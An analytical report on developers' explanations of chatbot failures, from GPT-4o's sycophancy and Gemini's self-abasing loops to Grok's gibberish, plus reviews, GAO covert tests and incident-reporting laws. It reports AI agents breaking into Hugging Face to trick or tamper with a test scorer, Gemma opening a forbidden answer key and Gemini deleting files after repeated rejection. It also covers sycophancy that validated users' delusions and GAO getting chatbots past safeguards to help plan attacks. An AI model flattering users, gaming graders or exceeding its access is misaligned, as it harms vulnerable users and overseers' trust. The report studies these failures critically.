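OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, "generally looked good". So did its A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it required before release checked for it.

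The A/B test was a particularly poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such tests, and it had just trained the model partly on the same ratings. If the training had taught the model to flatter users to get thumbs-ups, the flattery would have improved its test results.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) confirm much of this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the April version, which staff called HH, did best among a handful of candidates in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top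 language. After the release, staff investigated and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The Times account differs from OpenAI's on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but didn't name it in the test results. In that case, OpenAI's phrase "felt slightly off" understates how well some staff understood the problem.

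The Times also reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, which helps explain why OpenAI preferred the users' verdict. The Decoder wrote that management approved the release "to prioritize engagement metrics". The Times reports only that OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than the testers' impressions, so it's unclear whether executives wanted more engagement for its own sake or took it as a sign that the model was useful. OpenAI's spokesperson said that people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

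### The version OpenAI restored

The May post covers an update that reached all users on 25 April and that OpenAI began to withdraw three days later. But ChatGPT was already flattering users in March. That month, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. One of these was the late March version, called GG, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding.

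An account that begins with the April update can't explain GG's flattery. If OpenAI first used thumbs-up ratings as a reward in April, they can't have caused it. If OpenAI had used them earlier, as the April post seems to imply when it describes learning from such ratings as normal practice, then a smaller amount of this training might have produced GG and a larger amount HH. The May post calls the signal "additional", which is consistent with both possibilities.

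The evidence that the repair worked is also mixed. OpenAI said it had restored a version with "more balanced" behaviour. It was probably more balanced than HH, but the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and reported that it went on validating some people's delusions through the spring and summer. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it can't account for most of that period.

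OpenAI gave no figures for either version, so it is hard to say how much less sycophantic GG was. Measuring sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. One way to compare the two versions would be to give both the same bad plans and false beliefs and count how often each endorsed them.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found it much improved in simulated crises. These results suggest that the problem came from how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o and is not inevitable in chatbots. They don't show whether the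 thumbs-up ratings were the cause, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

OpenAI also examined a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 per cent, or about 1.2 million. These figures describe the condition of users rather than how often the model flattered them, and many of these users may have been unwell before they opened ChatGPT.

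The evidence partly supports OpenAI's account. The ratings are a plausible cause of the sharp change in April, and the company's staff reached the same conclusion when they examined the update. But the account doesn't cover the flattery that existed before the April change and continued after it.

### Whether a costly admission deserves more trust

A developer that blames training is faulting its own model, and people reasonably give more weight to an admission that hurts the person who makes it. In its May post, OpenAI also disclosed things outsiders could not easily have discovered, such as the testers' unease and the missing test. Later reporting confirmed both, which is a better reason to trust the post than its tone of regret.

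But how much an admission hurts a company depends on what else it could have said. Altman had announced the new personality himself, and ChatGPT was flattering people who asked ordinary questions, so OpenAI couldn't easily have blamed hostile users or an unapproved edit. Google was in a similar position because Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, had already written on X that Google designed its image tools to reflect its users around the world. Both companies could also present the mistake as well-intentioned, since Google could say it had tried too hard to include everyone and OpenAI that it had listened too closely to its users.

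Training explanations are also harder to check. Anyone with access to a model can test a suspect instruction by pasting it into the prompt, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up ratings to see whether they caused the flattery. The public therefore has to rely more on the company's word when it blames training, which is also the more damaging explanation for the company to give.

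A developer can also admit to bad training and still make a lasting tendency look like a single faulty update that it can withdraw. The May post admitted to some lasting weaknesses, and OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. It said much less about why agreeable models would keep doing well at a company that counts returning users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

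## Isolated errors, poor sources and looping bugs: Google's accounts of Gemini's text

Google traced Gemini's false pictures to the way it had tuned the system, but it explained failures in Gemini's text more narrowly. It blamed odd questions and poor sources in May 2024, called a response "non-sensical" that November, and blamed a looping bug in August 2025. Each time, Google admitted the failure but implied that it was rare and no reason for customers to doubt the model in general.

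### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. These are short answers, written by a customised version of Gemini, that appear with the search results. Users soon shared one that recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza, and another that answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?"

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave the company's explanation at the end of the month in Google's *AI Overviews*. She wrote that the feature generally doesn't make things up as chatbots might, because Google designed it to show only information that top web results support. When it does go wrong, she wrote, it has usually misread the question, misread the language of a web page or found little good information. Practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and hardly any pages discussed the question seriously,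 but a geological software company had republished a satirical piece about it. Reid attributed the advice about glue to sarcastic or "troll-y" posts on discussion forums.

She also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some showing dangerous answers about depression, leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. She encouraged people to check by running the searches themselves. But by then Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, so a harmless answer could mean either that the screenshot was fake or that Google had fixed the fault.

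A lack of good information explains the advice to eat rocks better than the advice to put glue on pizza. Plenty of web pages explain how to make pizza, and how to stop the cheese sliding off is an ordinary question. Reid didn't claim otherwise, but the example shows that an AI Overview could go wrong even when the question was ordinary and sources were plentiful.

Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, also blamed the model. He called gullibility "a fundamental trait" of all large language models, and complained that Google's feature was repeating articles from the satirical newspaper The Onion and jokes from Reddit. In his view, the joke triggered the error because the model was disposed to take it at face value, which is compatible with Reid's account. An ordinary search might also have found the joke, but the reader would have seen it on Reddit among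 other jokes, whereas the AI Overview presented it as advice. Reid defended the feature by writing that the overview about rocks "faithfully linked" to its source, but Willison was objecting to the faithful repetition of satire.

Outsiders could test this by giving several models the satirical page and the question about rocks, then counting how often each recommends eating them. If some models treated the page as satire, a poor source would not be enough to explain the answer. Google's repairs don't separate the causes. Google limited satire and user-written content, which should reduce errors if sources were the problem, but it also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question, which would reduce errors of every kind.

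The only figure Reid gave was that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries for which an AI Overview appeared. She defined a violation as content that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". A wrong date or a misread web page would not normally count, and she didn't say whether the glue answer did. A unique query presumably counts once however many people type it, so the figure doesn't show how many people saw a bad answer.

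The figure therefore doesn't measure accuracy. Reid said only that AI Overviews were about as accurate in Google's tests as featured snippets, an older feature that picks out key information from web pages, and she gave no number for either. Outsiders who wanted to measure accuracy would need a random sample of real searches, because a list of sensible test questions would leave out the odd things people search for.

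### A message telling a student to die

On 13 November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was asking Gemini about the difficulties older adults have earning money after retirement, according to Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*. After he asked it to verify a fact, Gemini called him "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and asked him to die. TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* reported that his sister, who was with him, shared the chat log on Reddit.

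Google told several news organisations that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", and that this was an example. It said the response had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. TechRadar described this as blaming a technical error, but the statement it quoted doesn't mention one.

Google's word "non-sensical" is right if it means that the message had nothing to do with Reddy's question, but wrong if it means that the message had no meaning. The sentences were grammatical, addressed him directly and all made the same hostile point. Even in the first sense, the word only describes what happened and doesn't help predict or prevent another such message. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* adds that Gemini has filters meant to stop it from encouraging harmful acts, but Google's statement doesn't explain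 why they let through a request to die.

Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die* reported that many people on Reddit were discussing the message's cause. One unproven suggestion is that the conversation contained a hidden instruction. Google could presumably see everything the model had received. If Reddy had tricked Gemini, the company had an obvious reason to say so, as Microsoft had done with Copilot nine months earlier. Google didn't blame him, which is some evidence that it found no trick.

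Reddy's sister told CBS News that people who understood the technology had said "this kind of thing happens all the time", though she had never seen anything so malicious. Neither she nor Google gave figures for how often it happens. Google's promise to prevent "similar outputs" is also hard to check, because the company didn't say what it had changed or what it would count as similar. Another threat to a user would clearly count, but it is less clear whether the self-abusive messages Gemini produced the following summer do.

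### Gemini calls itself a disgrace

Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* reported that in June 2025 a user posted a screenshot in which Gemini wrote, "I am a fool." It added that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer described the case of another user, who had asked for help with a coding bug. After repeated failures, Gemini said it was about to have a "complete and total mental breakdown". It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and all possible and impossible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Android Authority reported a third case, in which Gemini called itself useless and an idiot while merging some old files.

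On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, wrote on X that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". According to Windows Central, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, then told Ars Technica that the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that updates were already out.

Loops of this kind do occur, because a model's own words become part of the text it continues. Once a sentence has appeared three times in a row, the text resembles others in which a sentence keeps recurring, so a fourth appearance becomes more likely. Each repetition tends to strengthen the pattern. The loop ends when the model happens to produce something else or when software cuts it off. If the chance of another repetition were fixed at 90 per cent, a run of 86 would occur about once in 8,600 attempts,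 whereas at 99 per cent it would occur in 42 per cent of them.

A loop therefore explains the 86 repetitions. It may also explain the list before them, since "a disgrace to my family" follows naturally from "a disgrace to my profession". But it doesn't explain why Gemini began insulting itself. A model stuck in a loop could just as well repeat a line of code or a cheerful promise to try again.

Gemini has also got stuck repeating ordinary text. In *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Google employee reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly wrote the same sentences after reading his project's documents. The same system prompt and tools worked well with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini wasn't putting itself down in his case, as it was in the June screenshot, which showed no loop as Engadget described it. Gemini therefore seems to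 have had two separate problems, both of which appeared in the most famous conversation.

The spokesperson's figure doesn't distinguish them either. "This bug" could mean any endless repetition or only the self-critical kind.

### Distress under repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) later tested when models write this way. They gave nine models, including Google's Gemini and Gemma, which anyone can download, tasks such as impossible number puzzles, then told them several times that their answers were wrong. They collected 4,000 responses from each model, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated each response for frustration from 0 to 10. A second model rescored a sample of 260, and 78 per cent of its scores were within a point of Claude's.

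More than 70 per cent of eight-turn conversations with the largest Gemma model contained strong negative emotion, meaning a score of 5 or more. The rate was below 1 per cent for every model outside the two Google families. Most of the rejections were as mild as "No, that's not right. Try again." Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its worst replies degenerated into capitals and broken sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle, but its replies didn't degenerate in the same way.

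To find out where the tendency came from, Soligo and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. They took the opening words of 20 frustrated Gemma replies, had another model reword them, and asked each model to continue. Before post-training, Gemma and two rival families, Qwen and OLMo, behaved much alike. Post-training made Gemma's continuations more frustrated and the other two's less so. From a neutral opening to a number puzzle, 6 per cent of the post-trained Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, against 2 per cent before post-training and none for the post-trained rivals. Google's post-training therefore appears to have strengthened an existing disposition.

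The researchers further trained Gemma on 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, to prefer the calm one. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent across all the tests, including those that had nothing to do with numbers. Telling the original model to stay calm had worked much less well.

The same study found something like Kilpatrick's loop. When the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of an extremely frustrated reply, 38 per cent of its continuations were still highly frustrated. None of the models they tested this way recovered consistently. So post-training affects how readily a model starts producing frustrated text, and the tendency to continue its own text makes it carry on. Kilpatrick's explanation covers only why the frustrated text continues, not why it starts.

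Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Google, but anyone can download Gemma and repeat the tests. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, ran similar tests and compared the results with matched conversations that contained no rejections. After four rejections of ordinary requests, Gemma's average frustration score was 4.58, against 0.33 in the matched conversations. It fell almost to zero after the user said something neutral. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a new message gives the model something else to continue, whereas a half-written reply gives it only the same text to continue.

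Gemma also broke rules more often after rejection. It did so at 65 per cent of opportunities after seven rejections, against 49 per cent after seven neutral replies, mostly by opening an answer key it had been told not to use. That makes the deleted files of June 2025 seem more important, though Jhaveri and colleagues tested only one model and are cautious about the cause. Their measures of frustration inside the network predicted rule-breaking, but small artificial increases in those signals did not produce it.

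These findings are stronger evidence about Gemma than about Gemini, whose training outsiders can't inspect or repeat. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same tendency more weakly. The comparison included GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so at least some of the tests took place months after Google's updates. Either the updates didn't remove the tendency or the researchers tested a version of Gemini that never received them. *When AI Takes the Couch (2025)* gave chatbots psychological questionnaires designed for people, and Gemini scored between 28 and 65 for compulsivity, while Grok never exceeded 19. But some results depended on the format of the questions, and a chatbot that gives troubled answers to a questionnaire won't necessarily break down over a coding task.

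The research supports both a loop and a trained disposition as explanations. The term "looping bug" reasonably describes the 86 repetitions, but it poorly describes a model's tendency to write about its own worthlessness when its code fails.

### Grok's gibberish

In August 2026 Grok produced nonsensical text. A user who asked for a PDF got a reply that began with strings of unrelated words like "match it without your and they", and a reply to the word "balls" mentioned a horse. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, users told TechCrunch that they first noticed the trouble on a Wednesday morning in Grok Lite, a version of the chatbot. TechCrunch couldn't reproduce it. The Italian site TecnoAndroid, in *Grok impazzisce sul web*, reported that answers often began sensibly before becoming incoherent, that the mobile apps seemed unaffected, and that complaints had stopped by Friday.

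The problem started suddenly, ended quickly and affected only one version of Grok, which suggests a fault in the software that ran that version rather than something the model had learned. The output was also random words, which don't reflect an attitude to anybody. But xAI published no technical details and didn't say how many people the fault had affected.

The only explanation came from the Grok account on X, which told a user that the "pure word salad" was a "rare temporary generation glitch". It recommended starting a new chat and pointed out that xAI's status page showed no incidents. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) printed this as a statement by the company. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary saying that xAI acknowledged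 "a temporary bug". The entry cites no source for the acknowledgement, which may well be the same reply.

Musk had rejected this sort of evidence a year earlier, in August 2025, after X briefly suspended the Grok account and Grok gave users several conflicting reasons, including its statements about Gaza and a technical fault. Musk replied that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know why it ...", according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025).

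The account name doesn't show whether a chatbot or xAI's staff wrote the reply, because xAI has also used the account for real statements. The same account posted the company's long explanation of the "MechaHitler" posts, quoted in Willison (2025), which included details that only xAI's staff could have supplied. But a chatbot could have put together the reply about gibberish from the complaint and a public web page. Some users still got gibberish after following the reply's advice to refresh.

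A reply like this counts as a developer's explanation only if someone at the company wrote it, approved it or later stood by it. xAI is still responsible for what Grok tells customers about its own faults. But Grok's use of the word "rare" isn't evidence unless it had access to figures on how often the fault occurred, and nothing suggests that it did.

### What "isolated" commits a developer to

A developer that calls a failure rare or isolated is making a claim about how often it happens, even if it gives no number. As with Microsoft's assurance about Copilot, outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the company's counts and knowing how it looked for failures.

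How a company searches for violations matters most when the rate is very low. To be about 95 per cent confident that violations occur in fewer than one in 7 million queries, a company would have to inspect around 21 million random queries and find none. Google presumably relied on software and complaints instead. If these methods caught only a tenth of the violations in AI Overviews, the true rate could have been as high as one in 700,000.

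An average can also hide a failure that is common in particular circumstances. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 contains seven rejections in a row, and that the chatbot expresses distress in 70 per cent of those conversations and in no others. It would then express distress in 0.07 per cent of all conversations. The company could truthfully report "less than 1 percent", although a user whose code kept failing would usually see the behaviour.

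Only Google's logs can show whether Gemini's self-abasing messages were spread thinly over recipes, homework and code or concentrated in long coding sessions after several failed attempts. Google was right to treat them as an occasional malfunction if they were spread thinly, but if they were concentrated in those sessions, Gemini was unreliable at a job Google was selling it for.

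## Who can check a developer's explanation: outside reviews and reporting duties

A developer holds most of the evidence that could confirm or refute its explanation, and each kind of evidence would answer a different question:

| Evidence | What outsiders could learn from it | A case where they lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often the failure happened, and to whom | Copilot's threats, 2024 |
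| The full text the model received, with dates | Whether the named instruction was in force at the time | Grok on South Africa, May 2025 |
| Saved copies of the model | Whether the behaviour returns when the named cause does | Bing Chat, 2023 |
| Results of internal tests | How well the company's own experiments support its account | Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 |

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Logs contain users' personal conversations, models are valuable property, and full test results could help people defeat the safeguards. But a company could still show the evidence in confidence to an independent reviewer, as it shows its accounts to an auditor. Publishing a selection, as xAI did with Grok's prompts, is less useful because outsiders have to trust that nothing important is missing.

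### The review at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are programs in which a model carries out long tasks with little supervision. The harm came from what the agents did rather than anything they told a user, so this was not a chatbot incident, but it is a useful contrast because OpenAI let outsiders examine its records and published its own report alongside theirs.

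The reviewers came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (reprinted in beSpacific, 2026) names three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes that the company let them talk to staff and read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the agents wrote out for themselves as they worked. The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI.

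The reviewers had agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that related behaviour began in May and continued after 13 July. The reviewers also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they can't be cited as confirming it.

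Even so, the reviewers changed the account of the cause. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The reviewers read what the agents had written when they joined the attack. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for particular solutions, and others for passwords or shared computing resources.

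The two motives call for different fixes. If the agents mainly wanted the answers, OpenAI could guard the answers better. If they mainly wanted to fool the scorer, they would have had a reason to attack even if they already had the answers. Within hours, they had found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly feared that the scorer would fail them for it.

An agent's stated reason does not prove its motive. But the agents wrote these reasons while deciding what to do, rather than afterwards in reply to a reporter, and the reviewers could compare them with what the agents did next. These reasons are therefore much better evidence than any of Grok's statements about its prompt.

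The review did not explain why the models tended to behave this way. METR had proposed a much fuller kind of investigation, which The Decoder summarises. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes addressed the underlying cause. They would need to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also train versions of the model without parts of that data and see what changed. Such an experiment would have settled much of the argument over ChatGPT's flattery.

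The reviewers of the July intrusion could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the reviewers from trying to reproduce the incident. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

OpenAI held the evidence, but The Decoder reports that the company took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were the intruders. A developer that names a cause on the day of an incident may therefore have examined very little of its evidence.

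### GAO's covert tests

An investigator who only wants to know whether a safeguard works can use the product as a customer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, did this in spring 2026 without telling the developers, and published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its staff chose the four most-used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and randomly assigned each to one of two invented plots, an attack with explosives or one on the electrical grid.

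All four chatbots resisted at first, but GAO got past their safeguards, and within 12 hours each had supplied information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable", though IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that they contained errors, such as inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match any scheduled event. GAO says the information "wasn't new". It thought the danger was that the chatbots could turn it into a plan in hours rather than weeks or months.

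GAO's tests contradict any claim that the chatbots' safeguards reliably stop a determined person, but they don't show how often the safeguards fail or which company's are worst. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO accepted both limits when Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised them. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured how much a chatbot adds to what a person could find without one. That is a fair criticism of any claim about added danger, but it has no bearing on whether the chatbots gave answers their makers had tried to prevent.

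According to IBTimes UK, Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI made the same point about ChatGPT in a statement to ABC News, quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). A developer can nearly always say this truthfully by the time an investigator publishes. The explanation is at least testable, because if it is right, the newer model will resist attempts that worked on the older one.

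OpenAI tested that prediction itself, and nobody outside the company has verified the results. It gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses, and Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies and said that Astra refused the requests that had produced them.

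The replay is a real reproduction check, but it shows only that one approach no longer works. If GAO's staff had been talking to Astra, they would have reacted to its first refusal by trying something else, as people trying to get around a safeguard do. A stronger test would give new investigators the same 12 hours with the new model.

OpenAI's count of three bad responses and GAO's conclusion that ChatGPT gave usable help can both be true. Three in 325 is less than 1 per cent, but someone planning an attack can ignore the other 322. Answers that are harmless one at a time may also be useful together. According to MeriTalk, GAO's staff assembled their plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these from what ChatGPT had contributed. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and stood by its conclusion.

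SpaceXAI, the company that now runs Grok, said that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that it ranks the paid American accounts GAO used as less risky than free or foreign ones. This implies that GAO faced weaker safeguards than some other users would have, which an investigator could check by repeating the test from a free account. The explanation offers little reassurance, though, because a malicious person can also pay for an account. SpaceXAI also said that "Every layer of our technology stack has been improved", including the model's training, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

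GAO labelled the chatbots A to D without disclosing which was which, and it withheld the requests it gave them, citing the risk that others would repeat the experiments. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents readers from comparing a company's reply with its chatbot's results. For example, they cannot judge OpenAI's complaint about attribution without knowing which of the four plans came from ChatGPT. A company could send the same letter whether its chatbot produced the most detailed plan or the least detailed. Outsiders therefore cannot test most of what the replies claim, in this case partly because of what GAO withheld.

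It also put Anthropic in a position somewhat like that of an outsider trying to check a developer's explanation. The company asked GAO for any further detail it could share "so that we can reproduce the results", Scripps News reports.

A chatbot's behaviour alone can reveal little about its cause. For example, two of the companies' systems later removed parts of the investigators' chat histories. GAO could not determine whether safeguards or an error caused this, IBTimes UK reports. Each company could presumably have found out from its logs.

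### What the law requires developers to report

Reporting laws could give regulators the evidence that the public lacks. But the main laws covering advanced AI models define a reportable incident by the harm it causes, and most chatbot failures since Tay have caused offence or embarrassment rather than the kinds of harm those laws list.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation. Since August 2025 it has obliged developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

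- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act itself requires only "relevant information". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it calls for a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter.

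The European duty would not have covered most of the earlier incidents. Bing's threats, Gemini's false pictures and its advice about glue would have qualified only if somebody had come to serious harm. Gemini's message telling a student to die would probably not have qualified either, because he was not seriously hurt. ChatGPT's flattery is more likely to have qualified. If the chatbot contributed to serious harm in any of the mental health crises that The New York Times found, OpenAI would have had to report it, and the code would have called for an explanation of the cause. Grok's sexualised images of real people might have qualified as a breach of privacy rights. Its antisemitic posts are harder to classify, because offensive speech does not necessarily breach an EU obligation.

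When a developer has to report an incident, it reports to the AI Office. Officials could then ask for the logs and check the developer's explanation, but the public might still be told nothing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold, which none of the chatbot failures comes close to meeting. Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage.

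The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 intrusion is closer to that description, but Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so a lawyer could argue that it qualifies or that it doesn't. The required report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, but it doesn't have to explain why the model behaved as it did.

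New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It does not take effect until January 2027 and, like California's law, would not have required developers to explain any of these chatbot failures.

The November 2022 complaint about Sydney would also have fallen outside all three laws, because as far as anyone knows the chatbot did the user no serious harm. A report at that point, naming the model that wrote the insults, would have reached a regulator before Microsoft released the new Bing.
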